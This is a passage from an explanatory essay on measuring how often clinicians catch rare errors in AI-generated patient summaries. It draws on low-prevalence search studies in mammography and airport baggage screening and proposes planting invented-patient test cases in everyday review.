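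### When errors are rare

The tool is wrong in half of the 40 test cases, but perhaps in only one in 50 cases on the ward. Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as volunteers did when they searched mammograms for rare cancers. Kunar describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did.

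Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session. The practice had missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six readers missed an average of 12% in the laboratory. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so those tumours were visible.

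The settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. The readers knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues think this would, if anything, have made readers try harder in the clinic. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that chance could explain. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, so in the clinic the readers may have been worse at telling cases with cancer from cases without it, as well as less willing to flag them. These estimates are rough because they come from only 50 cancers and pool the results of many readers.

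Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people consistently became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. They found no reliable change in d′, which suggests that rarity mainly shifts the threshold for reporting a target, not the ability to distinguish targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, so the average shift may be too high, but its direction is clear.

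If the same holds for neglected evidence, a test with many AI errors could give a fair estimate of d′ but overstate the detection rate on the ward. Whether it does hold is uncertain, because these were all visual searches. A doctor who stops expecting errors may no longer open the scanned documents, and then d′ would fall too.

Making errors as rare in the test as on the ward would solve the problem, but reviewing would take too long. If the AI neglects evidence in one case in 50, a test needs 4,050 cases to include 81 neglect cases, which is 135 hours of reviewing at two minutes per case. It would take less time to compare displays in a test with many errors, then plant a few neglect cases in everyday work to measure how often reviewers catch them there.

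The researchers should wait until the end of the test to tell reviewers whether their answers were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They suggest that people learn not to expect a target after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers.

### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have for years tested security officers, known as screeners, by planting test cases in their real work. Threat image projection software merges an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library with the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software chooses a position and angle, then adjusts the colour and brightness to suit the objects that overlap the threat. The screener has to decide whether the bag contains a threat, as with any other bag.

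The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version kept in UK law, specifies the feedback. A message must appear when the screener catches a projected threat, misses one, or flags a bag that had none, and when a projection visibly fails. After a catch or a miss, the threat stays on the screen with the message. The system must be able to keep each screener's results for at least 12 months. Software that automatically clears simple bags must not clear one with a projected threat, because the screener would never see it.

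Screeners usually catch about 80% to 90% of projected threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), which found a rate of 88% at one European airport. When 51 screeners there rated 600 of the images, 34% appeared to have a visible flaw or show an unrealistic situation, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe or a gun on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with threats projected into bags. The screeners may therefore have caught some of the threats because they were skilled at recognising fake images.

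Planted threats may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters and added trials that always contained one. In one experiment, detection in the ordinary trials rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. The gain came mainly from the letter that appeared most often in the added trials, for which detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. If doctors respond similarly, planting only missed allergies might do little to help them notice neglected kidney tests.

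Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each case.

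A planting programme also needs independent oversight. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the US screening agency required monthly checks of each screener's results and extra training for low scores, but that nearly 14% of airports reported no results in the 2013 financial year. Officials attributed this to software problems, which had led staff to switch projection off on new X-ray machines, and to older machines that could not upload results automatically. According to GAO, the agency has since acted on the recommendation to collect complete results.

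The audit also covered a separate programme in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. When a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in tests run by local staff. Officials suspected the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. In a hospital, someone outside the department should therefore choose and insert the planted cases.

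### Planting cases in a hospital

Missing a fictional gun harms nobody, because it was never in the bag. If a hospital deleted an allergy from a real patient's AI summary and the doctor didn't notice, the patient could die. Planted cases must therefore involve only invented patients.

Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms invented names, dates of birth and identification numbers, with matching histories, and blocked them from official reports. No radiologist reported recognising one. Planted cases that involve prescriptions would need more safeguards, because an order can reach a pharmacist, a nurse or a billing office within minutes. The software would have to hold every order, referral and message for an invented patient, and someone would have to check each day that none had been sent. The software would also have to keep the case out of hospital statistics and any data used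 to train AI.

The software should reveal a planted case as soon as the reviewer signs the decision, whether or not they caught the omission. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report, so those who missed a cancer learned nothing from it. An immediate message also makes a doctor less likely to dismiss an alarming real case as a test, because the message never appears for a real patient.

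This method suits work that people do entirely from a record or an image, such as reading mammograms or checking prescriptions in a central pharmacy. It would not suit the junior doctor treating the woman with pneumonia, because the doctor would soon notice that an invented patient wasn't there. Planted cases also take time from real patients, so a hospital should keep them out of emergency queues. Staff should know that planted cases exist, as the radiologists did when they gave written consent, even if this makes them somewhat more vigilant.

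Airports use the scores to choose screeners for more training, but a doctor might see only ten planted omissions a year. A doctor who normally catches half of them would have about a 17% chance of catching three or fewer, and one who normally catches 30% would have about a 15% chance of catching five or more. A department with 20 doctors would collect 200 results in a year, enough to show which kinds of evidence its reviewers tend to miss but not to rank the doctors.
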